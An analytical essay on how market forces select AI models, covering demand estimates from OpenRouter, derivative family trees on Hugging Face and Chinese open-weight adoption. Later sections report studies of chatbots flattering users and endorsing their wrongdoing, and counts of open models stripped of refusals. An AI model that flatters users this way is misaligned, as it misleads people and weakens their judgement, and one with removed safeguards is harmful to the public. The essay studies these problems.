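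There is another reason to think 0.69 is too low. If it were right, a typical lab could raise its prices by 10% and lose less than 10% of its sales, so it should already have raised them. Zhang and colleagues also estimated λ from the response to labs' own price changes and got 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.49. Assuming that labs set prices to maximise profit gives between 1.39 and 1.87, depending on whether they take into account sales lost by their other models. At 1.87, the weaker model would need to cost about half as much as its rival, rather than a seventh as much, as at 0.69. So we can be fairly confident that these buyers pay for capability, but much less sure how much.

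The estimate of θ is steadier. It rises only to 2.88 when the equation has a separate constant for each lab in each quarter, which removes the effect of a lab's changing reputation. It drops to 2.00 when the capability score comes only from tests of agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps. If a lab's more capable versions are also more reliable or better at using software tools, θ includes the reward for those qualities as well as for the skills that benchmarks test.

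The effect of capability also seems to have weakened, from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards in a simpler version of the estimate. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because more traffic now goes to a few leading versions that differ little in ability. If so, other traits could have more influence on which leading model developers choose.

### Why a version loses its share

A model sold in 2024 answers questions today exactly as it did at release, but it loses share because the alternatives improve. In the logit model of customer choice, the growth rate of a version's share equals the growth in its appeal minus the share-weighted average growth in appeal across all versions on the market. This has the same form as the replicator equation, with growth in appeal in place of fitness.

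The appeal of a fixed version doesn't grow at all, if its price stays the same. Suppose it has an average share of s̄ and all its rivals' capability grows by g standard deviations a year. The rivals make up 1 − s̄ of the market, and each unit of capability adds θ to their appeal. The version therefore loses share at a rate of:

θ(1 − s̄)g

The best available capability rose by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and leading versions averaged a share of about 1.6% in their first year. Multiplying 2.74 by 0.984 (one minus that share) and by 1.03 gives a continuous rate of decline of 2.78 a year. A version that loses share at that rate halves its share every 13 weeks and keeps about 6% of its original share after a year.

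Sales records show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues call a version "frontier" if it ranks in the top tenth for capability at release. They track its share of revenue from its fourth week, once developers have had time to install it. From then, the median frontier version loses half its share within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20 weeks and about 96% within a year. Price cuts by older competitors explain almost none of this decline, because labs rarely change a model's price after release. But each of the four flagship models the study examines closely faced a new rival of similar or greater ability more than once every two weeks.

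Buyers move quickly when a better model appears. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, examined three launches on OpenRouter in early 2025 and found that use of the new models jumped and then settled within a few weeks. In the longer records, a new frontier version typically joins an application's ten most-used models one week after it reaches the marketplace. The full adjustment takes longer, with about half of the eventual change in shares happening within five and a half weeks, according to Zhang and colleagues.

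The two studies differ on which models lose share to a new one. Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of a frontier version's lost share to newer versions from other labs, and between a tenth and a third to its own lab's successors, depending on how closely a lab's models substitute for one another. Fradkin found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly displaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without an obvious drop in the use of its competitors. MIT FutureTech's workshop report *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* says that later work by Fradkin and coauthors similarly found that demand for new models rarely comes from users of other labs' models.

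Much of this disagreement probably comes from the difference between losing share and losing business. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Among frontier versions still on sale a year after launch, the median had lost more than nine tenths of its share, but its revenue was only 8% lower. A rival that attracts new work lowers every other model's share, even if it takes none of their customers. Fradkin looked for falling use around the date of a launch, which wouldn't detect this kind of loss. It would still be selection, which can happen while every model gains customers.

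Labs hold their market position much longer than their individual model versions do. Anthropic had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. Its Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought in more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025 but lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Traits that a lab passes on through its training recipe could therefore persist even as sales of each version collapse.

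The short life of a version also limits which faults customers can punish. If a fault takes six months to discover, the typical frontier version has already lost about three quarters of its share for other reasons. Customers can still leave the lab, but few will leave that version because of the fault. Selection among versions therefore acts mostly on what developers can notice within a few weeks.

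### Why role-play and translation change more slowly

OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, so Zhang and colleagues can measure how quickly frontier versions lose their share of the tokens in each. The table shows six of these uses. The formula above gives the predicted half-lives from the effect of capability, the market shares and the rate of improvement for each use.

| Use | Effect of capability (θ) | Predicted half-life | Measured half-life |
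|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.03 | 12 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Finance | 2.20 | 15 weeks | 19 weeks |
| Role-play | 2.23 | 18 weeks | 29 weeks |
| Health | 1.59 | 22 weeks | 38 weeks |
| Translation | 1.83 | 22 weeks | No decline |
| Trivia | 0.54 | 63 weeks | 37 weeks |

The formula does well on average, with a median ratio of measured to predicted decline of 1.02 across the twelve uses. It also explains some of the differences between uses. Programmers have more reason to pay for ability because a coding agent fails when its model fails, while a trivia app loses little from a wrong answer. Because programming makes up about half of the classified traffic, the figures for the whole marketplace closely resemble those for programming.

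But the formula predicts that role-play and translation should change faster than they do. Zhang and colleagues think slow adoption is part of the reason. In programming, a new version's share peaks soon after launch, but in translation, frontier versions averaged 1.6% of tokens in their second month and 3.0% around the end of their first year. A measurement over the whole year therefore mixes this long rise with any later fall.

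They also point to the cost of switching, because a developer has to test a new version on their own work and adapt their software to it. A company whose coding agent processes trillions of tokens a week can recover that cost within weeks, while a small buyer may never recover it. This would explain why old versions stay in use in lower-volume parts of the market even when better ones are available, although the study doesn't measure individual buyers' switching costs.

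A model's personality might seem to matter most in role-play, where a user may stay with an old version because they are attached to the way it plays a character. Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation. Old versions would also stay in use if the app's developer had never updated the model, or if users preferred a version that refused fewer requests.

The evidence that role-play users are unusually loyal is also weaker than the 29-week half-life suggests. A version's share in role-play halves in about 12 weeks when measured from its peak instead of from its fourth week. Starting at the peak exaggerates the decline, because a peak is partly luck, but the true figure may well lie between the two. In translation, share declines slowly on either measure. Capability may also matter in role-play, where its estimated effect is the second largest of the twelve uses, though the estimates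 are too imprecise for the ranking to mean much.

Many role-play apps rely on small models that hobbyists have adapted. Most of these models have no benchmark scores, so the study groups them into the outside option instead of analyzing them individually. It therefore provides the least evidence about the models people are most likely to choose for their personality. A better test of attachment would be to give users a more capable model at no extra cost or effort and see whether they go back to the old one.

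### Good enough, and sometimes better than the benchmarks suggest

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier work on OpenRouter and added records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and one is affiliated with Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. The researchers found that programmers used the most capable models on average and translators the least capable. Users paid $0.17 per million input tokens for translation, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation.

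Most buyers didn't use the best model on the market. In December 2025, models scoring about 0.6 or lower on Artificial Analysis's index processed about 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter, while the best model scored above 0.7. For many jobs, extra ability apparently wasn't worth the extra price. This fits the idea that buyers reward usefulness, as long as usefulness is judged job by job.

Price and benchmark scores leave much of developers' choice of model unexplained. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar scores, yet accounted for a minority of the tokens. They suggest that the benchmarks may miss important differences in ability, or that buyers may distrust open models because of weaker brands, privacy concerns or poorer customer support.

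The same puzzle appears among closed models. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost more than Gemini 2.5 Pro ($3 per million tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on one coding benchmark (60.4% without its extended reasoning mode, compared with 72.9%). Yet Claude remained more popular in both of the coding apps that Fradkin examined. This may be partly because Gemini had just launched and its free version limited how much developers could use it. But Fradkin also suggests that Claude may have had better "vibes" for coding, a stronger brand or closer integration with coding tools. Claude's success would count as usefulness if it wrote code that was easier to maintain, but would be closer to winning approval if programmers simply enjoyed working with it more.

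### Why one study found that price hardly matters

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the marketplace's own analysis, covers more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Its authors work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). They advise developers to stay flexible and use several models, which is also good for OpenRouter's business. Access to OpenRouter's internal records gives them more detail than outside researchers can get, but it isn't a reason to accept their interpretations.

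Researchers report that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and conclude that demand is fairly insensitive to price. In the logit model with λ = 0.69, a 10% price cut raises a version's relative share by about 7.5%, more than ten times the reported increase in use.

The main reason is probably that the two studies compare different things. Aubakirova and colleagues drew a trend line through a chart of models' prices and total use, without adjusting for how capable the models were. Expensive models tend to be better, so the chart combines a high price, which puts buyers off, with high ability, which attracts them. The slope of such a line is roughly:

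apparent effect of price = −λ + θ × (extra capability that goes with a higher price)

Suppose that models costing twice as much are, on average, 0.16 standard deviations more capable. With λ = 0.69, doubling the price alone would cut a model's relative share by 38%. With θ = 2.74, the extra capability alone would raise it by 55%. Together, they would lower the share by only about 4%, which matches the nearly flat trend line. The 0.16 is hypothetical, but the example shows how buyers who care about price could produce a chart in which price hardly seems to matter. The studies also differ in other ways, such as whether they use actual costs after discounts or list prices.

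Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same model, so the model's ability stays the same when one host changes its price. They found an elasticity just above one, which means that a 10% price cut raises a host's traffic by slightly more than 10%. Changing hosts is easier than changing models, though, because the developer doesn't have to check whether a different model works, so this figure may overstate how readily developers would switch models to save money.

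The trend line is the least useful of these estimates for judging fitness. It shows which combinations of price and ability have done well, but not what would happen if a lab made its model cheaper or better.

### Do companies use one model or several?

Fradkin found that popular apps use several models. The coding apps Cline and Roo Code relied most on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also sent a lot of work to Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek. SillyTavern and Shapes Inc, which let people chat with characters, had their own mixes. If buyers sent each job to whichever model did it best, small differences in quality would quickly affect sales.

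Companies concentrate their use on one model more than apps do. In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of the firms that used several gave more than 90% of their work to one of them. Demirer and colleagues think these firms are experimenting, not matching each task to a different model. This can be consistent with the findings about apps, because an app like Cline has many users, who may prefer different models.

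A company that tests alternatives while keeping one main supplier can still respond to quality, but probably only through occasional switches. This gives the current supplier some protection, because a small improvement in honesty or accuracy might not justify the work of moving to a new model.

Aubakirova and colleagues similarly found that some groups of customers kept using the same model. They grouped each model's users by the month they first used it and counted how many came back later. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of the people who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, or Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, were still active in the fifth month. Among GPT-4o mini's users, only those who joined at launch stayed in large numbers.

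The paper calls this the "glass slipper" effect and suggests that these users had a problem no earlier model could solve, so they built their systems around the first model that solved it. This is plausible, but the data don't show why anyone stayed. Early users may also be the keenest developers, or those with the largest systems to move. A customer counts as retained after sending just a few requests, so a group can look loyal while the model's overall share collapses.

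Researchers can use surveys to ask companies why they chose a model. Demirer and colleagues note that earlier research on business demand relied almost entirely on surveys, including those by the venture capital firms a16z and Menlo Ventures. Usage records are better evidence of what companies choose, because people may describe their decisions as more careful than they were. But records alone can't show whether a firm keeps its supplier because it trusts the model's answers or because switching would be a nuisance.

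### Who and what the estimates leave out

OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the total market for inference (running trained models to answer requests), according to Nagle and Yue (2025) in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Its customers chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching, so they are probably more sensitive to capability and price than other buyers.

The OpenRouter data mostly exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which Zhang and colleagues expect to switch more slowly. They also exclude labs' own consumer apps, such as ChatGPT. Old versions may lose traffic even faster in those apps, but that would be weak evidence of what users want, because the lab usually changes the default model for everyone when it releases a new one. The OpenRouter estimates therefore can't show whether consumers reward flattery or prefer a chatbot that is hard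 to stop using.

They can't show whether developers reward honesty or safety either, because the demand equation measures neither. These traits may still affect sales, but their effects would be mixed with others. If more capable versions are also more honest, some of the reward for honesty would appear in θ. If all of one lab's versions are unusually careful, that lab's constant would include the effect, along with the effects of its brand and the quality of its customer service. A large θ is therefore consistent with buyers valuing honesty, ignoring it or preferring less of it.

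Some buyers may prefer fewer safeguards. Role-play accounts for more than half of open-weight model use in the data from Aubakirova and colleagues, who suggest that weaker content filters are one of the attractions. This is a guess, because they had no access to the conversations. Testing it would require measuring how often each model version refuses requests. Researchers could add that refusal rate, or the rate at which each version cheats on its tasks, to the demand equation and compare versions from the same lab with similar prices and capability.

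## Which models get copied and built upon?

People who make derivatives, such as hobbyists who adapt models for role-play, have somewhat different needs from an app's users. They need a model that fits on their hardware and has a licence with terms they can accept. Its default behaviour matters less, since they can change it.

### How a model leaves descendants

| Route | What happens | Does it need the weights? |
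|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training adjusts the model's weights | Yes |
| Quantising | Software rounds each weight to fewer digits, so the model takes up less memory | Yes |
| Adapter | A small file of extra weights changes the behaviour and leaves the original weights alone | Yes |
| Merging | Software combines the weights of two or more models | Yes, for every parent |
| Distillation | A developer trains a new model on the old one's outputs | No |

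Quantising can make a model small enough for an ordinary laptop. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 3.5 at 4 bits.

A lab that keeps its weights private can block the first four routes, or sell fine-tuning as a service on its own servers and terms. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall them and can control their use only through the licence. The published weights don't include the training recipe, though. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Other developers can modify these models but can't retrain them from scratch with one part of the recipe changed.

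Distillation is much harder to prevent, because anyone with access to a model can save its answers. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint report on Chinese AI models. According to the two chairmen, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of leading American models. A lab that finds such accounts can close them but can't recover the outputs already collected.

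A closed model may therefore have many unrecorded descendants. Developers who copy a model also choose which of its traits to copy. If a developer trains a new model only on the old one's answers to coding questions, the new model may learn to code like the old one and perhaps pick up some of its tone, but will probably learn few of its refusals.

### The family trees on Hugging Face

The best evidence about recorded descendants comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, for which Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on all 1.86 million public models on Hugging Face. Each model's page has metadata tags for its licence, languages, task and so on. One kind of tag names the model a derivative came from. The researchers used these tags to link children to parents and draw family trees.

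One fairly small family tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantised. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Many trees are similarly broad and shallow, but some lines on the site go back nearly 40 generations.

Laufer and colleagues treated the metadata as a rough equivalent of DNA and measured how much its wording overlapped between related fine-tuned models. Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did, as expected. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If they had copied a single parent with random errors, they would have resembled the parent more.

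A simple calculation shows why this is surprising. Suppose a tag has two possible values, and each child changes its parent's value with probability m, independently of the other children. The chances of a match are:

parent and child: 1 − m

two siblings: (1 − m)² + m²

If m, the chance that a child's tag differs from its parent's, is 0.1, parent and child match 90% of the time and siblings 82%. Siblings match more often than parent and child only when m is above one half. At 0.8, for example, siblings match 68% of the time, and parent and child 20%. So there must be some tags that most children change in the same way.

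Laufer and colleagues conclude that models mutate quickly and in a particular direction, but I expect some of the effect reflects changes in paperwork rather than in the models themselves.

Every fine-tuned model has a tag naming its parent, which its siblings share and the parent lacks. Fine-tuning software also fills in much of the documentation, and about 30% of derivatives have pages containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Models fine-tuned with the same tools would therefore have similar documentation even if they behaved quite differently.

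### Looser licences, fewer languages, thinner documentation

The researchers found that parent and child had different licences in 15% of about 320,000 pairs with recorded licences. The changes were mostly in one direction. Children of models with restrictive or commercial licences often had permissive licences, or "copyleft" ones, which allow reuse if the result stays equally open. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such provisions.

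Some of these changes may violate the parent model's licence. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure towards openness than fear of enforcement. Developers who carelessly pick the licence they always use would produce much the same pattern.

Derivatives also list fewer languages than their parents, and the languages they keep tend to include English. Their documentation pages are about half as long as their parents'. This makes sense, since someone adapting a model for one job has little reason to test it in thirty languages or write a long manual. But a model whose page lists only English may still work well in Chinese, because developers choose which languages to list.

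We can learn about the people making derivatives from these drifts, but the drifts aren't evidence of selection, which means that some models leave more descendants than others. In the Price equation, they belong to the second term, which measures how offspring differ from their parents. Permissive licences could spread this way even if permissively licensed models had fewer children than average. To test for selection, researchers would need to compare how many children similar models had under different licences.

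Metadata also contains very little information about behaviour. No tag records how often a model flatters people, makes things up or exceeds its permissions, so two sibling models with identical tags could differ in all of these.

### Which family has the most descendants?

Alibaba's Qwen is now by far the most common base for derivative models. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times the number for Meta's Llama, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Developers added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of the year, so the growth didn't depend only on new releases.

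The totals vary widely with the definition. Alibaba's own figure, which Fortune (2026) reported the same month, is more than 300,000. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* shows how such a gap can arise. By mid-2025, about 113,000 models used Qwen as a base, but over 200,000 had a Qwen tag.

Qwen also leads in a stricter count. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and those that only repackaged a model for use on personal computers. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

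Scientists have made a similar choice. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at which models researchers used in their papers. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one, and half of those used Qwen. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9% of all the single-family papers and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in 0.7%.

Most open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese models, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article by 华尔街见闻 on Hugging Face's August report. Some of these adaptations only converted a model to run on a particular company's chips.

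### Why American companies adopt Chinese models

The House chairmen found that American businesses, from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Their investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

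IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. Neither company had paid those developers, so spending figures would not reflect this use.

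The chairmen want to restrict Chinese models, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how good the models are. Three companies are a small sample, but their reasons fit the explanation based on usefulness well.

Customisation deserves more attention than it usually gets. It makes a model easier to build upon, though a company that only rents a finished model may have little use for it. Stanford HAI notes that Chinese labs have focused on efficient models that developers can deploy flexibly. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy, security, control and cost as further reasons for choosing open models.

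The effect of licences is harder to judge. Hugging Face found that over 80% of Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters had fairly permissive licences, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). But Llama led the field in 2024 with a licence that Laufer and colleagues class as commercial. Lambert and Brand call the same licence permissive and partly credit it for Llama's success. Since the leading Chinese models are also cheap and capable, their popularity doesn't show how much their licences helped.

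Chinese models may not stay cheap, either. The House chairmen say that leading Chinese developers are losing large sums while relying on state funds and subsidised computing, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A free model can spread without earning its developer anything, so someone else has to fund its successor. Part of Qwen's or DeepSeek's fitness may therefore come from a government that wants Chinese models to have influence abroad.

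Popularity probably also helps. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to further adoption. The third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions of other people's models, many of them Qwen models. Each Qwen version makes Qwen a little easier to build on. The loop can break, though. European models, mainly Mistral's, fell from 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 to 4% two years later.

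### Do derivatives keep their parents' safety training?

Labs usually train open models to refuse dangerous requests before publishing them. The House chairmen warn that derivatives carry the original model's behaviour into other products without disclosing its origin. They also say anyone can remove the safeguards from a leading Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Both could be true, since people who adapt a model change the behaviours they care about and may never examine the rest.

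Some developers remove models' refusals on purpose. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models altered this way on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people had made 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 for each original. Because the copies are in different accounts and on different sites, deleting the original doesn't remove the model from circulation. The number of originals published each month also rose, from about 89 before November 2025 to about 338 afterwards.

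Including merged models, the total is about 12,200, or half a percent of the 2.43 million public models on Hugging Face at the start of 2026. The true number is probably higher, because the search relied largely on keywords and would miss models whose descriptions don't mention the change.

These figures show that such models are widely available, but not that they are widely downloaded. 10a Labs counted repositories, and some of the busiest redistributors convert models in bulk, so a copy doesn't prove that anyone wanted it. The researchers also found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended these models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, an average of about seven each, so most probably have few users.

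People can remove a model's refusals deliberately, but a company might also weaken them by accident. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that safety training did, so training a model on customer-service records could be enough. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to give the original models and their fine-tuned versions the same behavioural tests.

It's also unclear whether safety training affects how many descendants a model has. Chinese models' share of new uncensored releases rose from 1% in early 2024 to about half, which 10a Labs attributes to Qwen's wide availability, not to a preference for Chinese models. If people who dislike refusals can remove them from a popular model, strict safety training may not reduce an open model's descendants by much. It may not add many either, since the House chairmen don't list safety training among the things that attracted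 American companies.

### Does copying reward the same traits as use?

Capability matters both for which models get copied and for which get built upon. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones on two public rankings in late 2024, and that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads the following summer. We would expect this order if developers were responding to quality, as they did on OpenRouter.

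The most copied models aren't always the most used. Qwen leads in downloads and derivatives, but DeepSeek had the largest share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter in January 2026, at 31%, followed by the phone maker Xiaomi at 27%. Meta's share of that traffic fell from 37% to zero in a year, though the data cover only the ten most-used open models each month and may miss some use of Meta's models. Developers kept building on Llama, which still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives.

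Size explains much of the difference. Among Hugging Face models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1%. A small model runs on cheap hardware, and automated tests may download it repeatedly. Few people can run a very large model themselves, so users pay a host, which may download the model once and then serve thousands of customers. Lambert and Brand found that DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer downloads than is typical for a model of its size, even though DeepSeek led in hosted use.

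A model can have many descendants and still have little influence. On Hugging Face, 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads, while 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of all downloads. Most derivatives are rarely used or built upon, and a family's influence may depend on the few that end up in popular products.

The people who make and repackage those derivatives have gained influence. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that these intermediaries now shape much of what ordinary users can run. This supports the view that AI has many breeders, though their main demands seem to be practical.

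End users have less influence over which models get built upon. A guest who asks Airbnb's assistant for help hasn't chosen Qwen and probably doesn't know the assistant uses it. If Qwen had a behavioral flaw that Airbnb's engineers had missed, the guest could select against it only by complaining or booking somewhere else.

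## Do users prefer models that flatter them?

Unlike an Airbnb guest, someone who opens a chatbot app for personal advice has chosen the product and can leave it for a rival. These users usually can't check the advice, so if any customers reward sycophancy, they probably do.

The experiments seem to contradict one another, largely because they compared different things. In some, people preferred the chatbot that took their side. In another, people liked an ordinary chatbot slightly less when the researchers made it more flattering.

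### Affirmed or condemned

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 AI models endorse what users have done. The models responded to 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing something potentially harmful, such as faking a supervisor's signature. In all 2,000 Reddit posts, the forum's readers had decided that the poster behaved badly. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

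The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points, because it matches the average of the three sets' results (48, 51 and 47). On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, so the models would have done so about 87% of the time. On the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero by design, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

For the advice requests and the harmful statements, these rates leave out replies that took no clear side, which were the majority. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. The researchers report the same pattern when they count the unclear replies in other ways. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

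Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how people react:

- In one, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a single reply, which either affirmed what they had done or told them they were in the wrong. Some replies were warm and chatty, and others were machine-like.
- In another, 801 people did much the same, but the researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.
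- In the last, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

In all three experiments, people rated the quality of the affirming replies about 9 to 15% higher. In the first and last, they also trusted the affirming AI's ability 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. A friendly tone made little difference. People thought better of a reply when they believed a person had written it, but its flattery affected them just as much when they believed an AI had.

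The affirmation also changed how participants saw the dispute. In the live chats, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read affirming replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

Many people didn't seem to know they were choosing flattery. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found that participants praised the affirming chatbot's objectivity about as often as the other chatbot's. This resembles Darwin's unconscious selection, since people could favour a flattering model while believing they favour a fair one.

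The experiments have an important weakness as evidence about the market. According to the same early version, one chatbot in the live chats had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". No company sells a chatbot that condemns everybody who asks for advice. People may have preferred the affirming one because they like affirmation, because they dislike a machine telling them off, or both. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. They also asked participants whether they would use the chatbot again, but didn't check whether they did.

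### Three chatbots side by side

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation with three chatbots, for three turns each. One supported the user's views, one stayed impartial, and one questioned the user's reasoning. All three ran on GPT-4o, and participants saw them in random order as Models A, B and C. When participants then chose the chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the one that supported their views. About a third would have picked it if style made no difference.

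Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

This looks like selection for winning approval, and only slightly for usefulness. It also differs from what people say they want. In another of the group's studies, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want for a personal problem, and they valued understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI. But in a further study, 391 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, and those with the sycophantic one felt they had received more understanding and validation, though they didn't feel better informed.

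A company that asked customers in advance what they wanted might therefore conclude that they wanted information. A competitor that tracked which chatbot they returned to would conclude that they wanted warmth and agreement, and would probably gain users from the first company.

Still, 45% of participants chose one of the other two chatbots, a large minority for a company to serve. This fits Boudry's expectation that varied selectors will support a variety of models.

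The neutral chatbot was also blander than the chatbots most people use. GPT-4o tends to side with the user even without instructions, so the researchers added a second step to strip validating language from its replies. Participants' choices therefore show that most people prefer a supportive chatbot to one with the support removed, but not that they would prefer it to an ordinary chatbot, which already gives a good deal of support.

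### A chatbot that agrees even more

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made that comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30. Some had a right answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on the person's own values, such as how much of a sum to send to a stranger.

For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone or talked for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The researchers designed the first to resemble consumer products such as ChatGPT. The second had the same instructions, plus one to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

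The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the participant was leaning. The figure for the more sycophantic version was 77%.

After each chat, participants rated it for usefulness and enjoyment on five-point scales and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision. The researchers followed through on that choice for a randomly selected 1% of participants, so everyone had some reason to answer honestly. The table shows how the ratings changed with extra sycophancy and, separately, with a newer model.

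| Change to the chatbot | Usefulness | Enjoyment | Share choosing it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sycophantic instructions | −0.07 | −0.03 | −1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o | +0.18 | +0.12 | +5.6 points |

About 65% of people wanted the same chatbot again, and the extra flattery had only a small effect on that share. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about three points to roughly zero. We can be fairly sure that people had no strong wish for the added flattery, though we can't be sure that they disliked it. The newer model had an effect several times as large.

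People may have been reacting to the content of the replies rather than the flattery, because the more sycophantic chatbot also mentioned fewer facts and gave the correct answer less often when there was one. A company that added praise without cutting information might therefore get a better response. To test this, researchers would need to vary the tone of the replies while keeping their content the same.

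Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether models on the market had become more sycophantic over time. They sent the 60 opening messages from their experiment (30 decisions, with two possible leanings each) to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But sycophancy hadn't increased since 2024, with an estimated trend of −0.24 percentage points a year, indistinguishable from zero. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, so sycophancy seems to have risen early and then levelled off.

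However, all the messages were about the same 30 decisions. A model could have become more indulgent about family quarrels without giving a more slanted view of savings accounts.

### The preferred level of flattery

These results are consistent if people like flattery only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to this "bliss point".

Suppose we could measure flattery on a scale where 0 is a chatbot that condemns the user, 3 is neutral, 6 is an ordinary commercial chatbot and 7 is one with extra flattery. Suppose also that appeal to users peaks at 6, while the lasting benefit to them peaks at 3:

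appeal = 5 − 0.1 × (flattery − 6)²

benefit = 5 − 0.1 × (flattery − 3)²

| Chatbot | Flattery | Appeal | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemns the user | 0 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Neutral | 3 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary, slightly toned down | 5 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary | 6 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Extra flattering | 7 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

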